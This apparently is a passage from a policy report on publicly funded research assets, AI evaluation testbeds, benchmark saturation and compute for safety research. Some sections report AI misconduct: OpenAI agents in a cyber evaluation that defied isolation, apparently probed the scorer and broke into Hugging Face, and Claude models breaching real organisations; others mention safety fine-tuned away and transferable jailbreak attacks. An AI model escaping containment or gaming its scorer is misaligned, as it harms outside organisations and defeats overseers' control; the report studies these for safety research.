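Sharing an asset can bring in laboratories that could not use it before, as well as increase citations from those that already did. In the ATCC study, the number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98% after its material moved. Murray and colleagues found that the NIH agreements brought in new researchers and led to more varied research. Nagaraj and colleagues found that cheaper Landsat images particularly helped scientists with fewer resources.

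One argument from the economics of research is that progress depends on many people trying different approaches. The three studies support it by showing that newcomers arrived when access improved, but none isolates the value of their entry. The newcomers' papers could be better or worse than those established users would have written with the same support.

The newcomers also needed little else. An ecologist with a free satellite image and an ordinary computer could start work, at least on a small area. Processing was the next obstacle for larger areas, and *Satellite Remote Sensing of Alpine Vegetation Dynamics* credits cloud services such as Google Earth Engine with reducing it. Removing a barrier helps most when it is the last one, which may be why the pattern differs from that of the shared US computing facilities, where the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters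 of the time.

### A subsidy to established firms

SEMATECH was a shared research asset for large companies that had research budgets of their own. Fourteen American chip makers founded the consortium in 1987, when Japanese competitors were gaining ground. It worked on manufacturing methods and equipment, with a budget of about $200 million a year. The Department of Defense paid just under half, and each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

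Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe two ways the Sematech consortium might affect its members' R&D spending. Under "commitment", it makes firms pay for research that benefits the whole industry and that each would rather leave to others, so members' total R&D spending should rise, by at most the 1% of sales they pay in. Under "sharing", members stop duplicating each other's experiments, and their total spending falls.

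Their model of sharing is simple enough to work through. A firm's useful research is

own R&D + (1 + s) × u × (all members' contributions),

where s is the government's contribution per dollar from members, and u is how useful a dollar of SEMATECH research is to the firm compared with a dollar of its own. Take 14 equal firms that each contribute 1% of sales, with the government matching them dollar for dollar, so that s = 1. Together they fund research equal to 28% of one firm's sales. If u is 0.1, this replaces 2.8% of sales in the firm's own R&D for a fee of 1%, and its total spending falls by 1.8% of sales.

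Without the government's money, the same firm would pay the same fee to replace research spending worth 1.4% of its sales, and would still gain 0.4% of sales. So if firms only share research, they already have a reason to form the consortium, and the subsidy mainly lowers their costs. Commitment is a much better reason for public funding.

Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chip firms between 1970 and 1993, using data on 71 firms. They controlled for permanent differences between firms, industry-wide changes in each year, and each firm's age and past R&D. Membership was associated with a fall in R&D spending of 1.0% to 1.8% of sales. Using a middle value of 1.4%, they estimated that members spent about $300 million a year less on R&D than they would have without SEMATECH, equal to 9% of R&D in the sample.

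This result fits sharing better than commitment, but there are reasons for caution. Only 6 of the 14 founding members were in the data. Firms chose whether to join, and Irwin and Klenow's attempt to correct for this using firm size did not work well. They also compared members only with non-members, so if SEMATECH led outsiders to spend more, members would seem to have cut back even if they had not. In the unadjusted figures, members' R&D rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales after 1988, but non-members' rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%, perhaps partly because newer firms were more research-intensive.

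The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* calls the estimated fall small and only marginally significant. But Irwin and Klenow, who made the estimate, report it as statistically significant, and $300 million is not small compared with a government contribution of up to $100 million. This disagreement is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

There is evidence that SEMATECH's members reduced their research spending, which weakens its use as proof that consortia increase research. Members could have spent less without learning less if, for example, one shared test replaced ten identical ones. But the productivity estimates are too imprecise to show whether they learned more, less or the same. The evidence also does not show that the subsidy caused the fall in spending, because the subsidy and the sharing began together.

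Control of the consortium also shaped who benefited. Small firms complained that they could not afford the fee or spare their best engineers. The original rules made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members anything they had developed with SEMATECH's help. SEMATECH suspended this rule in 1991, which spread the benefits more widely but gave firms less reason to join. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium now gave too much of its money to equipment makers. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on defence funding by 1997, which suggests that the remaining members found it worth paying for.

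### Returns on measurement

Evaluations of public measurement work usually report much larger benefits, but they use a different method. Tassey, for example, gives an average benefit of $44 per dollar of cost across 19 NIST studies. Evaluators typically ask firms what they would have spent without a particular standard or test method, add up the savings over its life, discount later savings, and divide by the cost of developing it. There is usually no comparison group, so the result depends on the firms' estimates of costs that nobody observed.

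A hypothetical case shows how much the estimated return depends on what would have happened without NIST. Suppose a test method costs NIST $2 million, and 50 firms each say it saves them $200,000 a year. Over eight years the savings come to $80 million, or $40 per dollar spent, before discounting. If an industry association would have produced an equally good method two years later, NIST gets credit for only two years of savings, or $20 million. The return then falls to $10 per dollar, and lower still if the association's own costs would have been low.

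Averages can mislead too. Eighteen studies that each found a ratio of 5, and one that found 750, would also average about 44. If an agency mostly evaluates projects that it believes went well, the average will be higher than the return on its whole programme. The estimates can also be too low, because a survey of firms may miss savings that reach their customers. Even heavily discounted, these returns could justify a good deal of public measurement work, but they are not comparable with the estimates for ATCC or Celera, and a funder should not use them to rank the programmes.

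### Which results could carry over

The positive results come from assets with some favourable properties in common.

| Asset | Does it stay useful? | Can others safely have a copy? | Who controlled access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines at ATCC | Yes, with careful storage | Yes, for the tumour materials studied | A collection independent of the discoverers |
| Celera's gene data | Yes | Yes | Celera, until the public project read the same genes |
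| Engineered mice | Yes, while someone breeds them | Yes | DuPont, through patents, until the NIH agreements |
| Landsat images | Yes, and old images help to show change | Yes | The US government |
| SEMATECH's research | For a while, as chip-making methods age | Yes, but members had priority | The member firms |

Much of the benefit in the ATCC study depended on the materials lasting, since the estimated boost grew from 40% soon after the move to over 125% ten years later. For example, scientists deposited a microbe from Yellowstone's hot springs at ATCC when it had no known practical use, and more than 15 years later Kary Mullis used it in developing the standard method for copying DNA. An asset that is obsolete within a year offers much less of this long-term benefit, so its value to early users has to justify the funder's cost.

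The results for data, cells and mice also depend on copies being cheap and mostly harmless. Furman and Stern mention anthrax strains as a case where open access conflicts with national security. Nobody can copy computing time, so the Landsat and Celera results are weak evidence of what free compute would achieve. The surveys of academic computing cited earlier do not settle the question either. A public computing programme could produce better evidence by choosing at random among applications of similar quality, then comparing what successful and unsuccessful applicants published over the next few years.

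Control over access is the hardest property to reproduce for AI. Furman and Stern note that scientists may be reluctant to share materials with people whose experiments could undermine their findings. ATCC avoids this problem by holding its own copy, so a critic does not have to ask the discoverer. The public genome project could read the same genes without Celera's cooperation. Outsiders studying a closed frontier model have neither option unless its developer agrees to provide one or the law requires it.

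## Testbeds for evaluating AI systems

Outsiders cannot copy a closed frontier model, but they can build tests for it without the developer's help. Running some of these tests requires the developer's cooperation, but many need only the black-box access that any customer has. This makes testbeds one of the easier shared assets for a government to supply. Whether they are worth supplying depends on how long they stay useful and how reliably they measure what they are meant to measure.

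### The parts of a testbed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether an AI model can carry out a long cyberattack by itself. The network illustrates most of the parts a testbed can have.

- The task is what the model has to achieve. Here it must take over the whole network after starting with access to part of it, and AISI divides this into 32 steps.
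- The contained environment is where the model works. In this case it is a set of dummy machines that the model can attack without harming anyone.
- The connecting software, which researchers often call a harness, passes the task to the model, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results.
- The scoring method turns the model's behaviour into a number. AISI counts the steps a model completes and records whether it finishes.
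- The human baseline is how well or how quickly people do the same task. AISI estimates that this one would take a person 20 hours.
- Secret items are tasks or answers that testers withhold, so that no developer can train a model on them.

AISI also publishes Inspect, open-source software for building and running tests. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works through them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Researchers can replace any of these without rewriting the others. They can run other people's tasks on a new model, and they can add new tasks without writing their own connecting software.

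The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model finished The Last Ones. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. If the institute had recorded only whether a model finished, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step.

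The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because nobody defends it and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in. The result may also understate what the model can do. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the model was still doing better with more tokens up to that limit. On a second simulated network, meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

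AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed. The gap between one success and three is weak evidence of a difference in capability, because two equally capable models, each with a one-in-five chance of finishing, would differ by at least two successes in ten attempts each about 40% of the time.

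The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can also greatly change the result. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive puzzles whose goals players must work out without instructions. The foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The higher score may be a better guide to what OpenAI's customers can achieve. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but only if testers agree to use it.

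### What the parts cost

The human baseline can be one of the most expensive parts of a long test. Suppose, for illustration, that a testbed has 50 tasks of 16 hours each, and three experts at $150 an hour attempt every task. The baseline would cost $360,000, compared with $22,500 if each task took one hour. Estimating the time, as AISI did with its 20-hour figure, is much cheaper than timing several experts, but nobody can be sure the estimate is right until people attempt the task.

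Long tests are also expensive to run. Ten attempts at a task that each reach AISI's limit of 100 million tokens use a billion tokens in total. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, testing one model would cost $5,000 for one such task, or $250,000 for 50.

Writing the tasks takes experts too. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives some evidence on their pay, using data on over 1,000 professionals who did structured AI work through the company micro1. On average they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35% to 50% more. The data cover AI training and evaluation work in general, and micro1's business is supplying such experts, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of writing safety tests.

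The parts also differ in how easily teams can share them.

| Part | Main cost | Can other teams use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Experts' time to write and check it | Yes, but publishing it may shorten its useful life |
| Contained environment | Engineers to build it and keep it secure | Yes, though each team may need its own running copy |
| Connecting software | Engineers to keep it working with new models | Yes, at almost no extra cost |
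| Scoring method | Checking that it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | Yes, unless it gives away the answers |
| Human baseline | Experts' time to attempt the tasks | Yes, at no extra cost |
| Secret items | The cost of the tasks, plus a trusted holder | Only if the holder runs the test for them |
| Running the test | Tokens or computing time | No, but they can use the published results |

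The connecting software and human baselines are the clearest cases for sharing, because another user costs almost nothing. Sharing secret test items requires an institution as well as a website. NIST runs a small example, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it says tests volunteers' models on unseen data in an environment that NIST keeps closed. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, anyone who accepts the rules can take part, and NIST posts every result with the name of the submitting organisation. The first tasks concern images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks are not closely related to the safety of frontier models, but the same arrangement could be used for safety tests.

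Test questions are harder to keep secret when the model is closed. A tester who submits them through the developer's interface reveals them to the developer, and has to trust the developer not to keep them for training. The alternative is to run the model on a computer the tester controls, but the developer may not allow this.

### Saturation

Tests of AI systems now saturate quickly, meaning that the best models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems. The best model then scored about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

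Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also rising quickly. People can solve all of its environments, but the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness in September. Models still have some room to improve on the benchmark, but probably not for long.

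Earlier benchmarks also became outdated quickly. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language test on which models passed human performance within 18 months. But it now costs more to write a replacement that is difficult for the best models.

A test can also run short of hard tasks long before models solve everything in it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be between 15% and 95%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) therefore treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A model that can do 20-hour tasks may score about the same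 on this test as one that can do 100-hour tasks.

Esposito and Zhang offer a simple model of this process. They write a system's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity,

where validity measures how well the test separates the best current systems. A question adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to what those systems can do. Everyone passes a much easier question, and everyone fails a much harder one.

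A hypothetical test has five questions, with difficulties from 1 to 5. Each question adds 1 to the test's validity if its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems, 0.5 if it is one level away, and nothing otherwise.

| Ability of the best systems | Validity | Noise in the score, if its basic size is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | The score carries no information |

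A test made up of the same five questions can be informative for AI systems at level 3 but useless for those at level 7. A funder who pays for the questions once gets a test that works for only a few levels of progress. To keep it useful, someone has to keep adding questions at level 6 and above, and Esposito and Zhang argue that each level costs more than the last because fewer people can write questions for it.

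Saturation is less of a problem when a government only wants to know whether a model can do something, such as take over a weakly defended network, because a clear pass answers the question. It matters more when the aim is to rank models, follow a trend or find out how far beyond the threshold a model has gone. AISI has this problem with its own cyber tests. No model could complete its expert-level single-skill challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview now succeeds at 73% of them. AISI expects undefended networks to stop showing differences between the strongest models, and plans to build new networks with monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

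### Errors and leaked answers

Some benchmarks contain errors from the start. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs by running automatic checks on their code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The share is probably lower among the unaudited problems, because OpenAI chose the ones where faulty checks were most likely to show up.

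The audit also found that frontier models' training data included some of the problems. A model that has memorized a published solution can score well without being able to do similar work on new software. This inflation need not cancel out the points lost to faulty checks, and both errors usually affect some models more than others, so even the ranking may be wrong. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) no longer measured coding ability well.

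In Esposito and Zhang's model, leaking a question adds bias, which more attempts cannot average away, and reduces the question's contribution to validity. In the five-question example, only the hardest question still contributes at level 6, where it adds 0.5. If a leak removes 80% of that contribution, validity falls to 0.1 and the noise rises from 2 to 10. The last useful questions therefore most need protection from leaks.

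Keeping test questions secret makes leaks less likely, but it means fewer people look for mistakes. FrontierMath's problems are mostly secret, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A funder can pay independent experts to check secret questions before anyone uses them, which would cost more at the start but might prevent a year of misleading results. A benchmark that replaces a faulty one also needs checking. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified, in the same year that it audited SWE-bench Verified.

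### Tests that reached real organisations

A faulty test environment can harm people who had nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's August 2026 report found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

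Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were the likely cause. A contained environment therefore needs monitoring as well as barriers, because without monitoring the testers may first learn of an escape from the victim.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Such failures also interrupt research. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations after the breaches, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

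A publicly maintained environment might have prevented some of this. Anthropic's cases involved misconfiguration, and a standard environment that specialists maintain and many teams inspect would probably have fewer such mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 organisations each run their own environment, and each environment has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average two of them will have a flaw, and the chance that at least one does is 88%. If all 20 organisations instead use a shared environment with a 2% chance of a flaw, the average number exposed falls to 0.4. But if the shared environment does have a flaw, all 20 are exposed at once, and a model that learns to escape from one copy can escape from all of them.

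The benefit also depends on developers using the environment. They test unreleased models on their own computers and may not want to send them to a government. They could download a public design instead, but they could misconfigure it as easily as their own. The Hugging Face case is less encouraging than Anthropic's because the agents were working against the limits of the test. Nothing in these incidents shows that government engineers would have built an environment that could have contained those agents.

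A more modest public role would be to publish a reference design, pay outside specialists to attack it, and circulate every fault they find. This would help university teams most, since they have fewer security staff than OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies could also compare their own environments with the design.

### The argument for public funding

Esposito and Zhang think governments should fund tests of frontier models the way they fund other scientific measurement. They argue that hard questions are becoming more expensive, that the people who pay for a test cannot keep its benefits to themselves, and that AI companies have a stake in the results.

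Arrow's argument that private firms underinvest in research because they capture only part of its benefits also applies to tests. In a hypothetical example, spending $I million on a test creates $4√I million of social value. The best amount to spend is then $4 million, which creates $8 million of value. A private producer that captures a quarter of the value earns $√I million, so it maximizes its profit by spending $250,000, a sixteenth of the best amount.

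AI companies' interests make the problem worse, because a company gains from high scores and so has a reason to influence what a test contains. It can raise its scores without changing how a test is marked, by encouraging tests of what its models do well. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the market produces too few independent tests and too many tests that make models look good. They also think companies waste money by each solving the same evaluation problem privately.

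One proposal is to create public institutes, legally independent of AI companies, that keep current test questions secret and publish everything else about how they work, including who wrote the questions, how the institute checked for leaks and when it retired old questions. This division is sensible because it keeps the questions out of training data while letting outsiders judge the institute without seeing the questions.

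One objection to public funding is that private tests already exist. METR, Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation, all private organisations, produced most of the results in this section, and OpenAI itself found the faults in SWE-bench Verified. A government that duplicated this work would add little and might displace the charitable money that pays for some of it.

The reply answers the claim that nobody will build tests better than it answers the claim about independence. Epoch AI has disclosed that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. That doesn't show that OpenAI misused them, but outsiders have to rely on assurances that it didn't. OpenAI's audits were useful, but it also competes on the benchmarks it audits. Public money could pay for independence without creating a new institute, for instance by letting METR or Epoch turn down money from the companies whose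 models they test.

Esposito and Zhang's argument is weaker in treating a test as a public good. A test with secret questions is closer to a club good, because its owner can charge for running it, although the published result is a public good. The fees may cover the owner's costs, but the most likely customers are the developers, and an evaluator who depends on their fees has a reason to please them.

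Hard tests may not always need rare experts. ARC-AGI-3 was almost impossible for AI models when it appeared, even though people could solve all of it. Testers can also make a task harder by making it longer, as AISI did by linking 32 steps. Some questions may become cheaper as AI systems learn to help write them, though a model's developer would then need to show that the model had not seen them. Difficult work appears to cost more, based on pay figures from micro1, but a government could afford a premium of 50%.

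Public funding seems most justified for work that private testers have the least reason to do, such as checking questions before release, replacing tests that no longer work but still attract attention, and securing environments for teams that cannot do it themselves. It is unclear how much of this work is missing, because private evaluators publish little about the tests they would build with more money.

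### What governments plan to build

Governments have announced many AI testbeds, but most would help companies and scientists use AI. For example, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) invest in testbeds where researchers can build new AI systems and "translate them to the market" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). These testbeds would cover sectors such as farming, transport and healthcare. The plan also calls for a virtual proving ground at the Department of Defense, which DefenseScoop (2025) lists among the measures to speed up military use of AI.

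The plan also makes other proposals that are closer to safety research, including a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, and a national event where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. It also asks NIST and other agencies to develop the science of evaluation. None of these proposals is a permanent testbed for safety researchers. The American Institute of Physics reports that NSF promised testbeds to evaluate real-world AI systems "with transparency and rigor". These could serve safety research if NSF lets researchers choose what to test.

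CAISI would be the natural US host for safety testbeds, and its joint work with AISI on Kimi K3 shows that it can use one. But NIST (2026) lists the spread and adoption of AI in the US economy first among CAISI's areas of focus, which also include the secure use of American AI and tracking competition with China. An institute can be independent of developers and still serve a government's commercial aims, a problem that Esposito and Zhang's proposal does not fully address.

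Several bills in Congress would go further.

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would create testbeds across NIST, NSF and the Department of Energy's national laboratories to study the "capabilities and limitations" of AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. Senators reintroduced it in February 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* notes that it would bar organisations under the control of foreign adversaries from using NIST's resources.
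- The draft Great American AI Act, which two House members released in June 2026, would have the same three agencies set up a testbed programme in which public and private laboratories evaluate AI systems together, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes.
- The TEST AI Act of May 2025 is narrower. The Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2025) presents it as a pilot run by NIST and the Department of Energy to develop measurement standards for AI that federal agencies use. An earlier version passed a Senate committee but never reached a floor vote, according to CDO Magazine (2025).

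The first two could fund safety research or product testing, depending on how the agencies run them. The TEST AI Act would mostly make the government a better-informed customer. An agency that tests a system before using it may avoid harm, but the act would not necessarily give outside researchers anything to use.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, published an AI strategy in February 2026. The UK government says UKRI will spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years. UKRI wants "national AI testbeds" by 2031, but it lists them under the use of AI to make science faster and easier to reproduce. It plans separate testbeds to help sectors such as health, food and energy adopt AI sooner. Research on safety and assurance (showing that a system is fit for its purpose) comes under another heading, where UKRI mentions tools and training but no testbed. Not all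 of UKRI's testbed spending should therefore be counted as support for safety research.

The EU's testing and experimentation facilities, which began work in 2023, are also mainly for testing products. Companies can use them to try out AI and robots in realistic conditions in farming, healthcare, manufacturing and cities before selling them. A hospital might learn there that a diagnostic tool fails on its older scanners. This testing can make products safer, but a researcher studying whether a frontier model hides its abilities during tests would need a different facility.

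Of these public efforts, AISI's work is the closest to a testbed for frontier safety. Inspect is already available to everyone, and the cyber ranges measure a danger that product testing would probably miss. The American bills could add something similar, but there is little time left to pass them. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, with $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor called the sum insufficient. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both houses in the November elections. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law.

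## Computing power for safety researchers

Most technical safety research, including running a testbed, requires compute. Public funding is harder to justify for compute than for a testbed, because two teams can't use the same GPU hour (one chip running for one hour) and cloud companies already sell compute. The case for public supply depends on how much compute safety projects need and why researchers would struggle to buy it.

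### What safety projects use compute for

The estimates below use rules of thumb. Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training one takes about six. Nvidia's A100 chip, launched in 2020, might do 100 trillion useful operations a second on this work, about a third of its rated speed.

| Task | A100 hours |
|---|---|
| Put 10,000 questions to a model with 70 billion weights, at 1,000 tokens each | 4 |
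| Run the same model through ten long agent tests of 100 million tokens each | 390 |
| Fine-tune (retrain) the same model on 10 million tokens | 12 |
| Train a model with 1 billion weights from scratch | 330 |
| Train a model with 7 billion weights from scratch | 16,000 |
| Train a model with 70 billion weights from scratch | 1.6 million |

The last three rows assume 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common ratio. At that ratio, a model with ten times the weights needs ten times the text, so training it takes a hundred times the compute. This is why researchers can fine-tune a fairly large model cheaply but can only train small ones from scratch.

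Inspecting a model's internals takes about as much arithmetic as running it, because the researcher records numbers that the model computes anyway. Training tools such as sparse autoencoders to interpret those numbers takes additional computation. Memory is often the more immediate limit. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs two A100s with 80 gigabytes each. Four such chips can hold about 160 billion weights, with no room for anything else. A model with a trillion weights would need 25 chips just to hold its weights.

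The few published figures for real projects fit these estimates. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that gives safety researchers free compute, describes a study in which researchers with a budget of a few hundred dollars fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU hour, $300 buys 100 hours, enough to repeat the fine-tuning run in the table several times.

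Whole projects use more, because researchers make mistakes and repeat experiments. The survey of foundation-model papers cited earlier found medians of four GPUs and 123 days. Four GPUs running constantly for 123 days would use about 11,800 GPU hours, though most projects surely leave them idle some of the time. According to the grant-finding website Granted, Anthropic's safety fellowship comes with roughly $60,000 of compute for four months. At $3 per GPU hour, that would buy 20,000 hours, or about seven GPUs in constant use. The source is weak, and fellows may spend some of the money on queries to closed models. Still, the amount suggests that Anthropic, which has far more compute than any university, doesn't think an ordinary safety project needs hundreds of GPUs.

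### What small open models can answer

Small models with downloadable weights are good for testing methods, as Cywiński and colleagues did with models in which they had planted secrets. They also suit questions about cause and effect in training, because a team can train the same model twice with one difference and compare the results.

Some findings from small models carry over to larger systems. A well-known study of automated attacks on the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models used the Center for AI Safety's cluster. The researchers developed their attack text on small open models and found that it often worked on closed ones too. They could check this because the public could query the closed models. Methods that need access to a model's internals are harder to check on closed models.

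Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat, because nobody can withdraw weights that a team has already downloaded. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all customers after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. A team halfway through a study of either model would have had to stop.

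Small models are much less useful for studying abilities they don't have. A model that can't plan a long cyberattack reveals little about how a more capable model would behave during one. Similarly, a model that can't recognise when it is being tested reveals little about deception that depends on that ability. Researchers can run an experiment on models of several sizes and extrapolate the trend to larger ones, but the trend may break where a new ability appears. More compute would let researchers follow the trend further by using larger open models or training larger models themselves.

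Compute therefore helps most with questions that need more than four GPUs but don't depend on access to a closed model's weights.

### Owned machines, vouchers and donations

A government can buy a computer and share it, give researchers vouchers for commercial clouds, or rely on companies and charities to donate capacity.

Owning a supercomputer is cheaper than renting one if people keep it busy. The UK government will have invested over £350 million by 2030 in two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If the whole £350 million went on those chips over five years, each GPU hour would cost about £1.50. Renting at $3 per GPU hour costs about £2.25, so owning would be cheaper if the chips were busy at least 65% of the time. This comparison is rough because some of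 the money paid for Zenith, which makes the £1.50 estimate too high, and the £350 million may leave out electricity or staff, which would make it too low.

Owning a machine also lets the government decide who uses it and what security rules apply. But the machine's capacity is fixed, while demand may be twice that capacity one month and half of it the next. The chips also age even when idle.

Vouchers for cloud computing let a team choose a suitable chip and stop paying when it finishes. The UK tried this in July 2026 with a pilot offering up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project. The *Cloud access call* (2026) was open only to small and medium-sized businesses, so university safety groups could not apply. Applications were open for only a week, and projects were due to start setting up in August.

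Vouchers are less useful when clouds have no spare capacity. FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* reports that Nvidia's finance chief told investors in November 2025 that the clouds were "sold out". Vouchers could mostly raise prices in such a market. A new public machine would also compete for scarce chips, but once it was running, changes in the rental price would not affect its users.

Donated capacity costs taxpayers little, and the donor decides how much to give, to whom and for how long. Sometimes the categories overlap. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a charity, gives away computing time on a cluster that uses Oracle's cloud hardware.

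### The UK's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's shared computing service for AI research. It launched in July 2025 with Isambard-AI and an older Cambridge machine called Dawn, which Zenith has since replaced. Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, puts Zenith's performance at about six times Dawn's.

Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations can apply for a small award of up to 10,000 GPU hours, to use within three months. This is equivalent to running about 4.6 GPUs constantly, slightly more than the academic norm of four. UKRI aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. A staff member lightly reviews applications and sorts them into three tiers. If applicants in the top tier request more than is available, UKRI chooses partly by lottery and favours people who haven't used the service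 before.

Larger awards take longer and involve more review. The government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, with between 50,000 and 1.4 million for each project. The largest award would run 160 chips for a year. Applicants had to review up to five competing proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their place in the competition. Applications closed on 17 July, and projects could start from 24 August.

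Both awards provide only computing time. A team can win 10,000 hours and have no money to pay anyone to use them, and a team that already has a grant for salaries still has to win compute in a separate competition.

The rules also affect how much of the machine goes to safety research. The example topics for small awards include resistance to attack and clear explanations of an algorithm's decisions, but assessors ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities. The priorities for the larger awards were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A team studying deception in language models might qualify under AI for scientific discovery if it was developing new algorithms, but it would be competing in a call designed for other purposes.

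The UK government mainly provides computing power for safety research through a separate route, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees the institute dedicated compute. In 2023, UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* promised the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to the resource. AISI has since used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. It did the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

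How much AISI gets is less clear. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed the roadmap but asked for more detail on allocation. A guaranteed share for AISI helps an outside team only if AISI works with that team or gives it some of the computing time.

Demand from other users is high. In three months, start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, according to *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) by Sovereign AI, the government unit that invests in British AI companies. Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million hours if all its chips ran without a break for a year. Applicants may ask for more than they need when the time is free, so the 67 million hours probably overstate the shortage. But a safety team has to compete with these users unless someone reserves hours for it.

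### American programmes that buy no chips

The NAIRR pilot began in January 2024 as a partnership between NSF, other federal agencies and private companies. The partners contribute computing time, data, models and software, which US researchers and teachers apply for through a shared website. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators received resources in the first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects.

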